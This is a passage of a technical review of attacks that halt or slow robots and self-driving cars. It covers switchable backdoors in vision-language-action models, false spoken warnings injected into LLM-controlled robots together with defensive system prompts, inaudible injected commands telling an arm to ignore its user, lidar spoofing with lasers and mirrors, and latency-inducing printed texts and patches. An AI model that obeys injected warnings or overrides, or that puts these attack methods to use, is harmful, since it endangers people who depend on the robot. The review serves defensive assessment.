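An attacker can also build a backdoor that can be switched off. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) add one word to the instruction to activate the harmful behaviour and another to suppress it, even while the other triggers remain. Two versions of the attack succeeded on 63% to 71% of the recorded frames tested. In their example, the arm moves away from its target and then returns to the task. The same method could be used to make a robot freeze at work but behave normally when a technician examines it.

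An attack's success on one model is a poor guide to its success on another. BadVLA made almost every task fail on the three models that Li and colleagues tested. On SmolVLA, Syeda and Elmahallawy measured its success at 38% on one dataset and 82% on another. When An and colleagues adapted BadVLA to π0 with an object-state trigger, its success fell to 11.2% in one suite. These studies measured success differently, but an assessor still needs results for the model and trigger being assessed.

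### Defences

Wang and colleagues call for defences against FreezeVLA but don't test any. *Beyond Patch Removal* lists four defences against adversarial patches in general: proving that a small patch cannot change the output, locating the patch, cleaning the image, and training the model on attacked images. Simple changes to the image may not stop a patch, since Han and colleagues report that theirs still works after common transformations.

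An and colleagues tested two defences against pose-locking. The first rejects any movement that ends too far from where the task requires the arm to be. With a limit of 0.1 metres, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 17.8%. However, this only works if the correct end position is known, and rejecting a bad movement doesn't complete the task. Unless another controller takes over, the robot may still not move, as the attacker intended.

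The other defence was further training on clean data. After 10,000 steps, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 67.7% in one suite and from 73.3% to 55.6% in another. A company that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own data therefore can't assume this will remove a backdoor, and checking where the model came from is a better first step.

A defence alone can also disable the robot. Li and colleagues added a protective text to every instruction to restrict OpenVLA to normal tasks. Their planted trigger's success rate fell from about 75% to zero, but the robot's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell to zero. Measuring only the trigger's success rate would make the defence look perfect.

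For models with an end-of-sequence token, designers could forbid that token until the output contains at least one movement. This would block the simplest form of FreezeVLA, but an attacker could aim for tiny movements instead. This rule could also force the robot to move when it should stop, such as when a hand is next to the cup.

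## Attacks that give the robot a reason to stop

If a hand is next to the cup, the robot should stop. An attacker can exploit this by making the robot detect a hand that isn't there. The policy then works as its designers intended, but on false information. Unlike FreezeVLA, such an attack doesn't require the model's parameters or calculated pixel changes.

An attack's success depends on which sources the robot trusts and what it can check. Suppose someone near a warehouse robot falsely calls out that its motor is overheating. If the robot accepts safety warnings from anyone it hears and can't read the motor's temperature, it has a good reason to stop and no way to check the warning. With a temperature reading, it could dismiss the warning almost at once.

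Vehicles have a similar problem with obstacles. A laser can make a car's distance sensor detect an object that doesn't exist, while a cardboard box at the roadside is real, and the sensor detects it correctly. Liu and colleagues' scheme would class the laser as an attack on the sensor and the box as an attack on the scene. A better sensor might reject the laser's false signal, but it would detect the box more clearly.

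### False warnings to a home robot

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) measures how often false warnings stop a simulated home robot. An ordinary denial-of-service attack overloads a computer with traffic. The paper calls its attack "semantic" because the robot stops in response to what the warnings mean.

A vision-language model chose the robot's actions. At each decision, it received a generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of what the microphone had supposedly picked up. It then selected one action from a list of about 25, including going somewhere, picking something up, stopping, waiting, alerting a person and acknowledging a message.

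The attacker could only add a short warning to the transcript. Steinberg and Gal used 15 warnings in everyday language. Some ordered the robot to stop, in English or Chinese, and one was a frightened plea. The rest reported a hazard such as smoke, a spill, a child nearby or a motor fault. The four models were Gemini 3 Flash from Google, GPT-5 Nano from OpenAI, InternVL3.5 from OpenGVLab and Qwen3-VL from Alibaba.

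Steinberg and Gal also varied how speech reached the model:

- A single transcript contained everything, including the operator's instructions.
- The transcript marked each speaker as verified or unknown.
- The operator typed the instructions, and the transcript contained only other speech.

Averaged over the four models, all warnings and all prompts, the robot made a hard stop in about 10% of trials with the single transcript, 9% with speaker labels and 3% with typed instructions. Adding speaker labels reduced hard stops from 11.8% to 4.9% on InternVL3.5 but increased them slightly on Gemini and Qwen.

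Keeping the operator's instructions out of the audio therefore looks useful, but Steinberg and Gal describe this setting inconsistently. In describing the setup, they say the false warning was in the transcript, but in their discussion they treat it as part of the typed message. If it was in the typed message, the result shows only that the models give more weight to transcribed speech than to typed text.

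### Hard stops and other disruption

In this experiment, the attack success rate (ASR) counts hard stops. Steinberg and Gal also report a disruption success rate (DSR), the share of trials in which the robot outputs any disruptive action that doesn't advance its task. These actions include false alerts to people and acknowledgements that replace the next step in the task.

Without an attack, the models made a hard stop in fewer than 0.5% of trials. With a false warning and no defence, the average rate across all 15 warnings was 9.6% to 40.4%, depending on the model. For the five most effective warnings, it was 45% to 84%. The comparisons of defences use only those five, so their results apply to an attacker who already knows which warnings work.

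Each defence changed the system prompt, the instructions a model reads before the conversation. Steinberg and Gal count seven defensive prompts, but one is the undefended baseline. The table shows average percentages across the four models, with the lowest and highest DSR for any one model.

| What the prompt tells the model | Hard stops (ASR) | DSR | Range of DSR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No defence | 67.6 | 72.1 | 45.0–96.0 |
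| Act only on a registered voice | 57.8 | 69.5 | 44.0–100.0 |
| Check the warning against the camera | 30.6 | 49.7 | 10.8–86.0 |
| Continue cautiously and alert the operator | 24.2 | 53.0 | 25.0–100.0 |
| Reason through four checks first | 22.0 | 42.3 | 14.2–100.0 |
| Distrust all audio | 11.7 | 40.9 | 5.0–98.0 |
| Wait for three consistent signals in five seconds | 9.1 | 40.9 | 5.4–87.0 |

Every defence reduced hard stops more than it reduced disruption (DSR). For example, distrusting all audio cut hard stops by 56 percentage points but DSR by only 31.

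Some defences made particular models easier to stop. The camera check raised InternVL3.5's hard-stop rate from 45% to 71%. The rule about registered voices raised Qwen's rate from 84% to 94%, perhaps because the model receives a transcript, which doesn't identify the speaker's voice. Software would have to check the voice before converting the speech to text.

The rule that requires three signals has the lowest hard-stop rate, but this result probably overstates how well the rule resists attack. The trials in the table used a single warning, and an attacker who can play one warning can usually play three.

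### Resisting false warnings and heeding real ones

The audio-distrust prompt tells the model that its audio transcripts are experimental and often wrong, and that it must not act on any command or warning in them. The next table shows the effect on each model in per cent, again using the five most effective warnings. The last column shows how often the robot was disruptive without an attack, which varied with the prompt.

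| Model | Hard stops, no defence | Hard stops, audio distrusted | DSR, no defence | DSR, audio distrusted | DSR without an attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0 | 5.0 | 77.0 | 5.0 | 4–18 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.4 | 1.7 | 70.4 | 26.7 | Not given |
| InternVL3.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 34.0 | Below 4 |
| Qwen3-VL | 84.0 | 10.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 9.8–59.8 |

The defence made all four models stop responding to most genuine hazards, even though it looks excellent on Gemini. Their response rates fell below 7%, and GPT-5 Nano's was 0.6%. The models were following the prompt, since a real warning about a trapped hand can contain the same words as a false one. Steinberg and Gal found no prompt that reliably separated real warnings from false ones.

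The 7% figure probably overstates the prompt's effect, because the models seldom made a hard stop for a reported hazard under any prompt. Across all prompts and ways of routing speech, hard-stop rates for individual hazard reports ranged from 1.7% to 10.9%. A robot that ignores most reports of a child in its way is worrying even without a prompt to distrust audio.

Whether a robot should stop for an uncertain warning depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the warning is genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine warning and C the cost of stopping for a false one. Stopping is the better choice if

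pH > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + H).

Suppose a false stop costs a warehouse 50 euros and ignoring a trapped hand costs 500,000. The robot should stop even if only about one warning in 10,000 is genuine. If the robot is supporting a patient, and a needless stop could do harm worth 100,000 euros, it should stop only if at least one warning in six is genuine. The same prompt can't be right for both robots. An attacker can keep playing false warnings until so few are genuine that stopping every time is no longer sensible, and people may then switch the warnings off.

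Qwen's result shows another way the defence can fail. Its hard stops fell from 84% to 10%, but in 88% of trials it acknowledged the warning instead. It typically replied that it had noted the alert, would not act on it and would continue with its instructions, and the task could not advance until the model was asked for another action.

How much working time the robot loses depends on how long each acknowledgement takes and how often false warnings arrive. If an acknowledgement takes two seconds, the robot loses a fifth of its working time when a false warning arrives every ten seconds, and all of it when one arrives every two seconds. A robot that could acknowledge a message while moving would lose almost no time, but the simulation allowed only one action at a time.

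It is hard to say how much of Qwen's 98% DSR the attack caused. Steinberg and Gal report an increase of 31.5 percentage points over normal operation, which implies that 66.5% of trials were disruptive without an attack. Elsewhere they give a maximum of 59.8% for Qwen without an attack, so the model's baseline performance was poor on either figure.

Steinberg and Gal also tested four-turn conversations in which the model had access to its earlier replies. Without a defence, the models made a hard stop on 24.2% to 87.0% of turns that contained a false warning. When the defence was to distrust audio, the highest hard-stop rate was 16.5%, but DSR was still 30.7% to 78.7%.

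Qwen's stopping rate rose from 28.2% at single decisions to 87.0% in conversation. Steinberg and Gal conclude that a conversation primes the models to stop, but the choice of warnings may explain much of the rise. The 28.2% is an average over more warnings than the 87.0%. With the five most effective warnings, Qwen stopped at 84.0% of single decisions, and Gemini and GPT-5 Nano stopped more often at single decisions than in conversation.

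### Warnings that a camera can check

Orders to stop worked better than reports of hazards. Across all models, prompts and ways of routing speech, the most effective order caused a hard stop in 33.9% of trials, while the most effective hazard report did so in 10.9%. That report was about overheating inside the motor, which the robot's camera can neither confirm nor rule out. Reports of a spill on the floor and of an approaching child, which the model could check against the camera image, caused hard stops in 2.4% and 2.0% of trials.

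Steinberg and Gal argue that the models partly check a warning against what they see. This is plausible but can't be the whole explanation, because a gas leak is also invisible, and warning of one caused hard stops in only 3.8% of trials.

DSR fits the explanation better. When all the speech was in a single transcript, the gas leak warning had the highest average DSR of the 15 warnings, at 59.0%, and the overheating motor had 52.1%, compared with 27.7% for a child in danger and 23.6% for a spill. The comparison is rough because several warnings are worded differently in the appendix, where these figures appear, than in the main text.

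The gas leak also shows a weakness of DSR as a measure. If someone reports gas in a kitchen, it is reasonable for a robot to alert a person, but DSR counts the alert as disruption. An assessor should therefore look at which actions make up the rate, because a high DSR from single alerts is much less worrying than the same rate from endless acknowledgements.

Cameras also miss things. The simulated robot saw each room from about half a metre above the floor, so a real child behind a sofa would be missing from its picture, just as an invented one would. If the model dismisses every warning it can't see evidence for, it will dismiss some warnings from people who can see a danger that the robot can't.

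### Different warnings and repeated warnings

Steinberg and Gal also gave the robot two or three warnings at once. They write that different warnings are 2 to 8 times as effective as the same one repeated, and in another passage 2 to 4 times. Their own table of hard-stop rates supports a smaller effect:

| Model | Same warning twice | Two different | Ratio | Same warning three times | Three different | Ratio |
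|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 77.5% | 1.03 | 80.0% | 98.3% | 1.23 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 69.4% | 96.7% | 1.39 | 59.4% | 95.6% | 1.61 |
| InternVL3.5 | 35.8% | 65.8% | 1.84 | 29.2% | 79.2% | 2.71 |
| Qwen3-VL | 45.8% | 90.0% | 1.97 | 43.3% | 90.0% | 2.08 |

Different warnings were more effective in all eight comparisons, which is convincing evidence of the effect's direction but not of its size. In their introduction, Steinberg and Gal attribute Gemini's 98.3% rate to multi-turn conversations, but the highest rate in the test of those conversations was 87.0%.

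Repetition sometimes made the attack weaker. Qwen stopped in 70.0% of trials after one warning, but in only 45.8% after hearing it twice.

Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of the same emergency, as a person would if two colleagues reported different signs of a fire. A simpler explanation is that each extra warning gives the attacker another chance to find words the models react to.

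The published averages allow a rough check. On its own, an order to stop worked in 19.5% of trials and a hazard report in 5.2%. If the two had independent effects, a mixed pair would work in

1 − 0.805 × 0.948 ≈ 24%

of trials, and two orders would work in 1 − 0.805² ≈ 35%. The measured rates were 31.3% for the mixed pair and 28.0% for two orders. Extra chances alone would favour two orders, so the result gives some support to the idea that the models combine evidence. These are averages over different models and warnings, however, and Steinberg and Gal present their explanation as a hypothesis.

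If they are right, the attack exploits the sensible practice of taking two independent signs of danger more seriously than one. A safety system can't tell from a transcript whether two warnings came from two people or from one loudspeaker.

### A model without its safety training

Steinberg and Gal tested whether safety training causes a model to stop for false warnings. They used a version of Qwen3-VL whose weights someone had edited to remove that training, a procedure called abliteration. The edited model made a hard stop in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original.

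This suggests that Qwen can obey a false warning without the part of its training that abliteration removes. Abliteration came from research on how models refuse harmful requests, which is a different behaviour from stopping when someone shouts a warning. A model could learn to stop this way from ordinary text or from general training to follow instructions, and abliteration would leave the effects of both largely in place. The test therefore can't rule out a role for safety training in a broader sense, and it covers only one model.

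Abliteration is no use as a defence either, because the edited model was disruptive in 65% to 95% of trials without any attack. With the prompt that asks for a camera check, its DSR was 33.2 points lower under attack than in normal operation, but this reflects how badly the model was working more than its resistance to false warnings.

### From a transcript to a real arm

Steinberg and Gal tested models' decisions, not a physical robot. They wrote the warnings directly into the transcript, so no loudspeaker had to play them and no speech-recognition software had to pick them out of workshop noise. Their rates measure how often a model chooses to stop once it has read a warning, but an attacker would also have to get the warning to the model.

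In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues tested that step on a real Franka arm. They used ultrasound or a laser to inject speech into the arm's microphone without people nearby hearing it. After the user gave an instruction, the injected voice told the robot to ignore it and not to move. The voice mentioned no hazard to justify the order, so the experiment tests the audio route more than the plausibility of a warning.

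The outcome depended strongly on the policy. With OpenVLA-OFT, a version of OpenVLA with improved fine-tuning, the arm completed 8 of 10 tasks without the attack and none with it. With π0 and π0-FAST, it completed 10 without the attack and 9 with it. With the original OpenVLA, the number fell from 5 to 3, a drop that could be due to chance in only ten trials.

The simulated results showed the same contrast over many more trials. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate fell from 97.1% to 1.8%, while π0-FAST's stayed at 85.5%. Lu and colleagues point out that OpenVLA-OFT follows language more closely because one of its components lets the instruction influence how it processes the camera image. They suspect that π0 and π0-FAST had partly memorised which task goes with which scene.

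If so, the false order failed on π0-FAST because language had little effect on the model's behavior, and a real order to stop might fail just as easily. This resembles the trade-off that Steinberg and Gal found with prompts, although here it would come from the model's design and training.

Lu and colleagues measured how often the arm completed its task. An arm that stood still and an arm that dropped the block both counted as failures, so the rates don't show how often the order to stay still worked.

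### Phantom obstacles for vehicles

Self-driving cars often detect obstacles with lidar, a sensor that sends out laser pulses and times their echoes. An echo that returns after 40 nanoseconds has travelled 12 metres, so the sensor records a point 6 metres away. An attacker who fires a laser at the sensor at the right moment can make it record a point where there is nothing.

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2019), by Cao and colleagues, used such points to hold a simulated car still. The car ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, and was waiting at a red light. The attack added a false obstacle just in front of it, and the car stayed where it was when the light turned green. Apollo can steer around a stationary obstacle, but by default only if it has at least 15 metres to do so.

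A real vehicle can produce about a thousand points in a lidar scan. With only 60 false points, Cao and colleagues created an obstacle 2 to 8 metres ahead in about 75% of the recorded scans they tried. The software classified all of these obstacles as vehicles. The same points also worked in more than 75% of cases, on average, over the next 15 scans, or about a second and a half.

A waiting car is an easier target than a moving one, because the attacker can keep the laser aimed at the same spot. Cao and colleagues also tried the attack on a moving car in simulation, and its speed dropped from 43 km/h to zero within a second. A real car could hardly stop that quickly, because it would have to brake at about 12 m/s², more than tyres normally allow on a dry road. The simulator did not model the car's physics and carried out whatever the software planned. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that their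 results don't directly show how the attack would perform on a road.

Whether the car brakes for a false obstacle also depends on the rest of its software. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on self-driving cars, the car brakes if its software gives lidar more weight than the other sensors and the object appears close to the car and persists for some time. A car that requires its camera or radar to confirm an obstacle would be harder to stop with this attack, but it might react too late to a real obstacle that only the lidar detects.

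More recent work has made lidar attacks cheaper and has tested them on a real car. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used ordinary mirrors that cost about 60 dollars in total. A mirror sends the laser pulse sideways onto another object, and the echo returns by the same route. The sensor assumes that the pulse travelled in a straight line, so it records a point behind the mirror at a distance of

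d = d(sensor to mirror) + d(mirror to object).

If a mirror 5 metres from the sensor reflects a pulse from the sensor onto an object 4 metres from the mirror, an obstacle appears 9 metres ahead. The object can be the side of the car itself, in which case the car brakes in response to its own reflection.

Yahia and colleagues tested this with a Kia Soul that ran Autoware, another open-source driving system. With two mirror tiles, the software detected an object of unknown type. With four, it reported a car with 65% confidence, which rose to 74% with six. The later stages of the software treated even the unknown object as an obstacle.

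With six tiles, the car stopped during autonomous driving at each of the three mirror angles tested. It was travelling at 8 km/h with a safety driver on board. The researchers write that the car stopped in "every successful attack", which doesn't show how many attempts failed.

The rear-end collisions in this work happened only in simulation. The attacked car braked from more than 25 km/h to a standstill in about a second, and the car behind hit it in all three mirror arrangements. Whether the rear car hits depends on how closely it follows and how late it brakes. The real test shows that mirrors can stop a car, but the danger to traffic behind it is still an inference, though a reasonable one on a fast road.

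Lidar attacks don't always aim to stop the robot. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026), for example, used false points in real streets and buildings to corrupt a vehicle's estimate of its position.

### Roadside objects and over-cautious planners

An attacker can also stop a car with real objects that the sensors detect correctly. In *Too Afraid to Drive*, Wan, Shen and colleagues (2022) looked for situations in which driving software fails to proceed although the road is clear. They studied the planner, the part of the software that decides whether to go, stop or change lanes. The attacker could only place or move ordinary objects such as boxes, parked bicycles and other vehicles. They excluded objects placed directly in the car's path, because stopping for those would be correct.

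Their program found nine flaws in three planners from Apollo and Autoware. Seven could make the car stop permanently, one could keep it from reaching its destination in another way, and one could cause an emergency stop. Eight came from safety margins or rules that were too cautious, and only one looked like a programming error.

One flaw in Apollo shows how this happens. The planner adds a margin of 0.4 metres to each object at the side of the lane and then checks whether the car, which is 2.11 metres wide, still fits. It therefore needs a gap of

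2.11 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.91 metres.

A narrow city lane is 2.7 metres wide. With a box 10 cm outside the lane on each side, the gap is 2.9 metres, and the planner classifies the lane as blocked because the gap is 1 cm narrower than it requires. A human driver would have almost 40 cm to spare on each side and would probably drive through slowly.

Autoware used an even larger margin of 1.2 metres. In simulation, a car stopped about 10 metres before two boxes that stood well outside an empty lane. It was still there half an hour later, and nothing in the code would have made it move on. Wan and colleagues then manually drove a real car past a box and a rubbish bin and fed the recorded sensor data to Autoware, which decided to stop in every frame.

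Another flaw in Apollo affected junctions where drivers take turns. The software treated bicycles parked at the roadside as traffic that had arrived first, so the car waited forever for them to go.

These results are from 2022 and concern open-source software, so they don't show that a current robotaxi has the same flaws, but developers can still use the method. For each situation, Wan and colleagues wrote a rule for when the car should not give up, such as when every object is outside the lane, and their program searched for arrangements of objects that broke the rule. It found each flaw in 46 seconds on average, while a general-purpose testing tool found none of them in 24 hours.

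Fixing the flaws is harder than finding them, because a smaller margin would get the car past the boxes but also bring it closer to a cyclist or a child at the kerb. Wan and colleagues suggest a margin that shrinks as the car slows down, since a slow car needs less room. The car could then creep through a tight gap instead of waiting in front of it. They did not test this, and the right margin would also depend on factors such as the size of the car and the state of the road.

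Ordinary traffic cones have stopped robotaxis on public roads. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo car that got stuck for more than ten minutes because of cones that didn't block its way. The car called for remote help twice, which made things worse, and a road crew eventually had to come. The car's display showed the cones correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner was at fault, but Waymo hadn't published a cause.

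In July 2023, activists in San Francisco deliberately stopped Waymo and Cruise robotaxis by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. The activists needed no equipment except the cones and no knowledge of the software. A car had no way to remove the cone, although anyone nearby could lift it off.

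## Attacks that delay decisions or keep the robot busy without progress

A robot can also stall because its decisions arrive too late. Suppose an arm has half a second of movement left in its queue. If the policy takes 200 milliseconds to deliver the next chunk of movement, the arm keeps moving without a pause. If an attacker increases that delay to 10 seconds, the arm moves for half a second, stands still for nine and a half, and then moves again.

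In a latency attack, the attacker slows the model down by giving it more work. Gu and colleagues point out in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that the model's answer may stay the same, so a check on answer quality can miss the attack. An attacker can also waste a robot's time without slowing its software, by making the robot take more steps than the task requires.

### How extra computation becomes a stall

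The time a program needs often depends on what is in the camera image. An object detector proposes many overlapping boxes around possible objects, and a filter compares the boxes and removes duplicates. A tracker then compares each remaining box with each object it is already tracking. Twenty boxes and 20 tracked objects make 400 pairs to compare, while 500 boxes and 1,700 tracked objects make 850,000. An attacker can cause such an increase with patterns that the detector mistakes for objects.

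For a language model, the extra work is generating extra text, one token at a time. At 70 milliseconds per token, a 20-token answer takes 1.4 seconds and a 700-token answer takes 49 seconds.

The delay affects the robot's behavior once the result misses its deadline. Depending on the software around the model, the robot then acts on an outdated view of the scene, holds its pose, or stops because a watchdog cuts the power.

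The same attack can therefore cause a crash in one robot and a halt in another. SlowTrack, an attack that floods a car's tracker with false objects, caused a crash in about 95% of simulated runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. Gu and colleagues note that a car programmed to stop safely when a result arrives late would have become unavailable instead of crashing.

### When a slower stage misses the deadline

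Let T be the normal time from camera image to action, and let f be the share of that time that one stage takes. If an attacker slows this stage by a factor A and nothing else changes, the new total is

(1 − f)T + fAT = T × [1 + f(A − 1)].

The robot misses a deadline D only if this total is greater than D. Gu and colleagues rearrange this to

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

For the arm with half a second of movement in its queue, T is 200 ms and D is 500 ms. If a vision-language model takes 80% of the normal time, the attacker has to slow it by a factor of more than 1 + 1.5/0.8 ≈ 2.9. For a tracker that takes only 5% of the time, the factor has to exceed 1 + 1.5/0.05 = 31.

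Slowing one stage can have a much smaller effect on the whole pipeline. SlowTrack made tracking 453.8 times slower on average, but the whole camera pipeline only 28.4 times slower. Putting both averages into the formula gives f = 27.4/452.8, so tracking normally took roughly 6% of the time. A 28.4-fold slowdown would still turn 200 ms into 5.7 seconds. Another attack, Groundswell, increased the number of candidate boxes about 188-fold, but increased the total time only from 15.2 to 41.4 ms.

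The attacker may also be unable to reach the required factor, because most stages can be slowed only up to a limit. Monteuuis and colleagues, whose evaluation Gu and colleagues discuss, looked at four published attacks on the filter that removes duplicate boxes. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, passes at most 25,000 boxes to this filter, and YOLOv8 at most 8,000. They timed the filter with artificial boxes and concluded that on a graphics processor, even the maximum number could not use up a time budget of 100 to 500 ms. On an ordinary processor, the delay could reach 2 seconds for YOLOv5 but stayed below half a second for YOLOv8. The attacks also did not transfer from one YOLO version to another, so the attacker would have to know exactly which detector the robot uses.

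The perturbation budget also limits the slowdown. TrackFlood attacks trackers behind newer detectors that don't use the filter. At a budget of 8/255, twice the one in FreezeVLA's main experiments, it made the pipeline at most 1.47 times slower with one common tracker, and no frame missed a 33 ms deadline. At 32/255, where changes to the image are much easier to see, it made the pipeline 13.5 times slower with a different tracker, and every frame missed the deadline.

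Most of these experiments altered the image digitally. Gu and colleagues also describe SlowPerception, which uses a projector to create false objects in the scene. It caused an average delay of 2.5 seconds, and the simulated car collided in 97% of runs. CP-FREEZER targets vehicles that share sensor data by radio. Its manipulated messages raised the processing time for a single frame above 3 seconds, and it succeeded in every trial on a real vehicle testbed.

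An assessor can measure T and f on the robot in normal operation and read D from its control software. Without these numbers, a published slowdown factor is little help in predicting whether the robot would stall.

### Signs that make a model reason at length

Language models are a promising target for attackers because generating text can take up most of the time between the camera image and the robot's action. In *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, Han, Wu and Chen (2026) slowed such models with readable text in the camera's view. They showed each model a road scene and asked what the vehicle should do. The model's instructions called for a decision in one sentence, but certain texts led it to reason at length before it decided.

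The attacker in this scenario has no access to the robot's model or its prompt. Han, Wu and Chen therefore searched for effective texts on a model they could run themselves, Google's Gemma3, and then tried them on others:

1. A language model wrote a pool of 1,500 candidate texts. The researchers measured how much each one lengthened Gemma3's answer.
2. They compared the answers to the 150 most effective and the 150 least effective texts, and identified words near the start of an answer that tend to precede a long one.
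3. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly recombines parts of the best candidates, assembled new texts. It scored most of them from the first 32 tokens of the answer. This took about 3 seconds per candidate, while some full answers took more than 80.
4. The researchers tested the four best texts on 3,000 road images that they had not used in the search, with three models and three runs per image.

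The shortcut in the third step worked reasonably well, with a rank correlation of 0.73 between the early score and the full response time.

They also printed a text on A3 paper and placed it about 1.9 metres from a camera on a small robot vehicle in an office. The table shows how many times longer the models took with the text than without it.

| Model | Four texts, 3,000 road images | Printed text, one office scene |
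|---|---:|---:|
| Gemma3 | 2.25–6.96 | 2.03 |
| Qwen3-VL | 1.81–3.11 | 2.06 |
| Kimi-VL | 1.15–2.24 | 4.74 |

The highest figure, 6.96, comes from the model the researchers used to develop the texts, so only the images were new. An attacker who does not know the robot's model should expect results closer to those of the other two models, where the best text reached 3.11. In the example with f = 0.8 and a 500 ms deadline, the printed text would cause a missed deadline at 4.74 but not at 2.06 or 2.03.

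The length of the text does not explain the slowdown. On a subset of 100 images, a long text about an unrelated subject left response times almost unchanged, at 0.97 to 1.04 times normal. A plain request to reason step by step multiplied them by 1.32 to 3.52, and one of the optimised texts multiplied them by 3.52 to 16.75. The 16.75 is again for Gemma3, although no text exceeded 6.96 on that model in the main test. The effect evidently varies a lot with the images, and perhaps with how the averages are calculated.

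An attacker who can choose the location could look for a scene where the text causes an especially long delay. In the slowest 5% of attacked cases, the extra delay was at least 29.5 seconds on Kimi-VL, 36.7 on Gemma3 and 69.5 on Qwen3-VL. A vehicle travelling at 30 km/h covers about 245 metres in 29.5 seconds.

But the experiment doesn't show that a robot would freeze. The vehicle in the office was stationary, and Han, Wu and Chen measured only how long the model took to answer. In one of their examples, the model needed 8.2 seconds even with the unrelated text. A model that slow could not steer a vehicle in traffic, though it might choose a robot's next task. Han, Wu and Chen also used the same prompt in all their experiments, so the texts may work less well on a robot with a different prompt.

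### When delays accumulate

The formula for A covers a single decision. If new requests keep arriving while the model is still busy, the delay can grow from one decision to the next. Tang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *VIDDoS*, model a driving assistant that has to finish each request before it starts another. If R is the time the model needs for the current request and Δ the interval between requests, the total delay C is

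C(now) = R + max(0, C(previous) − Δ).

Suppose a request arrives every second and the model needs 4 seconds for each. The first answer comes 4 seconds after its request, the second 7, the third 10 and the tenth 31. A robot that discards waiting requests and always takes the newest image would avoid this backlog, but each decision would still be based on an image 4 seconds old.

Tang and colleagues slowed the assistant down by covering a small part of each video frame with a patch computed from the model's parameters. On one set of driving videos, Qwen3-VL normally gave a two-token answer in 0.16 seconds. With the patch, it produced about 395 tokens in 15.57 seconds. Tang and colleagues call this a slowdown of about 15 times, but their measurements imply about 97 times. They appear to have mistaken the 15.4 seconds of extra delay for a ratio.

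A delay this long could easily defeat the purpose of such an assistant, which is to tell the driver when to take over. Tang and colleagues assume that a driver needs 2.72 seconds to regain control. If a hazard is 5 seconds away, the model has less than 2.3 seconds to respond.

Attackers who see only a model's replies can also use image patches to lengthen its answers. In *ChronoPatch*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) increased response times by 48% to 293% on four open models and by 82% to 129% on three commercial services. However, they computed a separate patch for each image, which would be hard to do for a moving camera, and they did not test a robot.

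### More steps at normal speed

An attacker can keep a robot busy even if every decision arrives on time. In *SABER*, a language model trained for the attack makes small edits to the user's instruction, such as changing a few characters or words. Across six VLAs on the simulated LIBERO tasks, these edits made action sequences 55% longer, reduced task success by 20.6% and increased violations of safety constraints by 33%.

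A task that normally takes 20 seconds would then take 31. The extra 11 seconds hardly matter if the arm is sorting groceries, but they could be too long if the arm has to close a valve before a tank overflows. The deadline formula does not apply, because the policy computes each action as fast as before. A monitor that measures only response times would not detect the delay, even if the arm kept circling the valve.

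The attacks seem to have delayed robots more often than they stalled them completely, since many of the attacked robots evidently still finished their tasks. Failed attempts could also account for part of the 55%, if the average includes them, because a robot that fails usually keeps trying until time runs out. The rise in constraint violations is a separate concern, because a robot on a needless detour can still hit something.

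### Limiting the work

Latency attacks depend on extra work, so designers can limit how much work each stage accepts. The limit applies whether the work comes from false objects or a crowded street, so the robot does not have to recognise an attack.

A detector has to limit the number of candidate boxes before the filter compares them, because that comparison is slow. Many detectors cap only their output, often at 300 boxes, after the filter has compared all the candidates. This cap reduces the tracker's work on each frame, but trackers keep objects for a while after they stop being detected. With 300 new false objects in every frame and each object kept for 30 frames, a tracker could end up following 9,000. SlowTrack still worked against a pipeline with a cap of 500 boxes per frame.

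*TrackShield* (2026) places the limit inside the tracker. Before the tracker compares objects with boxes, the defence caps the number of each at the 99th percentile of the numbers seen in normal operation. If the counts look abnormal, it also restricts the creation of new tracks and deletes tracks that are probably false.

Gu and colleagues report results from a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer often used in robots. SlowTrack raised the average number of tracked objects from about 20 to 1,678 and the tracking time from 3.27 to 139.90 ms. That increase of about 43 times is far below the 453.8 times in SlowTrack's own tests, so the slowdown clearly depends on the setup. The caps alone cut tracking time to 12.62 ms, and the full defence cut it to 6.27 ms. The share of frames that missed a 50 ms deadline fell from 100% to 0.7%. The defence took about a millisecond per frame.

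The defence reduces the tracker's accuracy more when it is set to react more readily to abnormal counts. In normal operation, the tracker scored 57.19 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure. The defence's most cautious setting lowered the score to 56.22, and its most aggressive setting lowered it to 14.70. An aggressive setting could therefore do serious harm even without an attacker, for example by deleting the track of a real pedestrian.

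*TrackShield* also does not restore accuracy during an attack. SlowTrack reduced the undefended tracker's score to 1.08, so a robot with the defence may get its result on time but without reliable pedestrian locations. If the software checks only whether the result arrived, the robot may keep driving when it would otherwise have stopped.

The caps do not cover the detector, its filter or the step in which some trackers recognise objects by their appearance. In one test with such a tracker, the recognition step took 10.85 of the 10.94 seconds that tracking needed under attack. The tests also used existing attacks, so they don't show how well the defence would work against an attack designed to bypass it.

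The software has to enforce a hard limit on the number of tokens a language model can generate, because the model may not follow an instruction to be brief. Han, Wu and Chen told their models to answer in one sentence, but in one case the model still produced 714 tokens over 47.7 seconds. At that rate of about 15 tokens a second, a robot that needs a decision within 5 seconds can allow at most 75 tokens.

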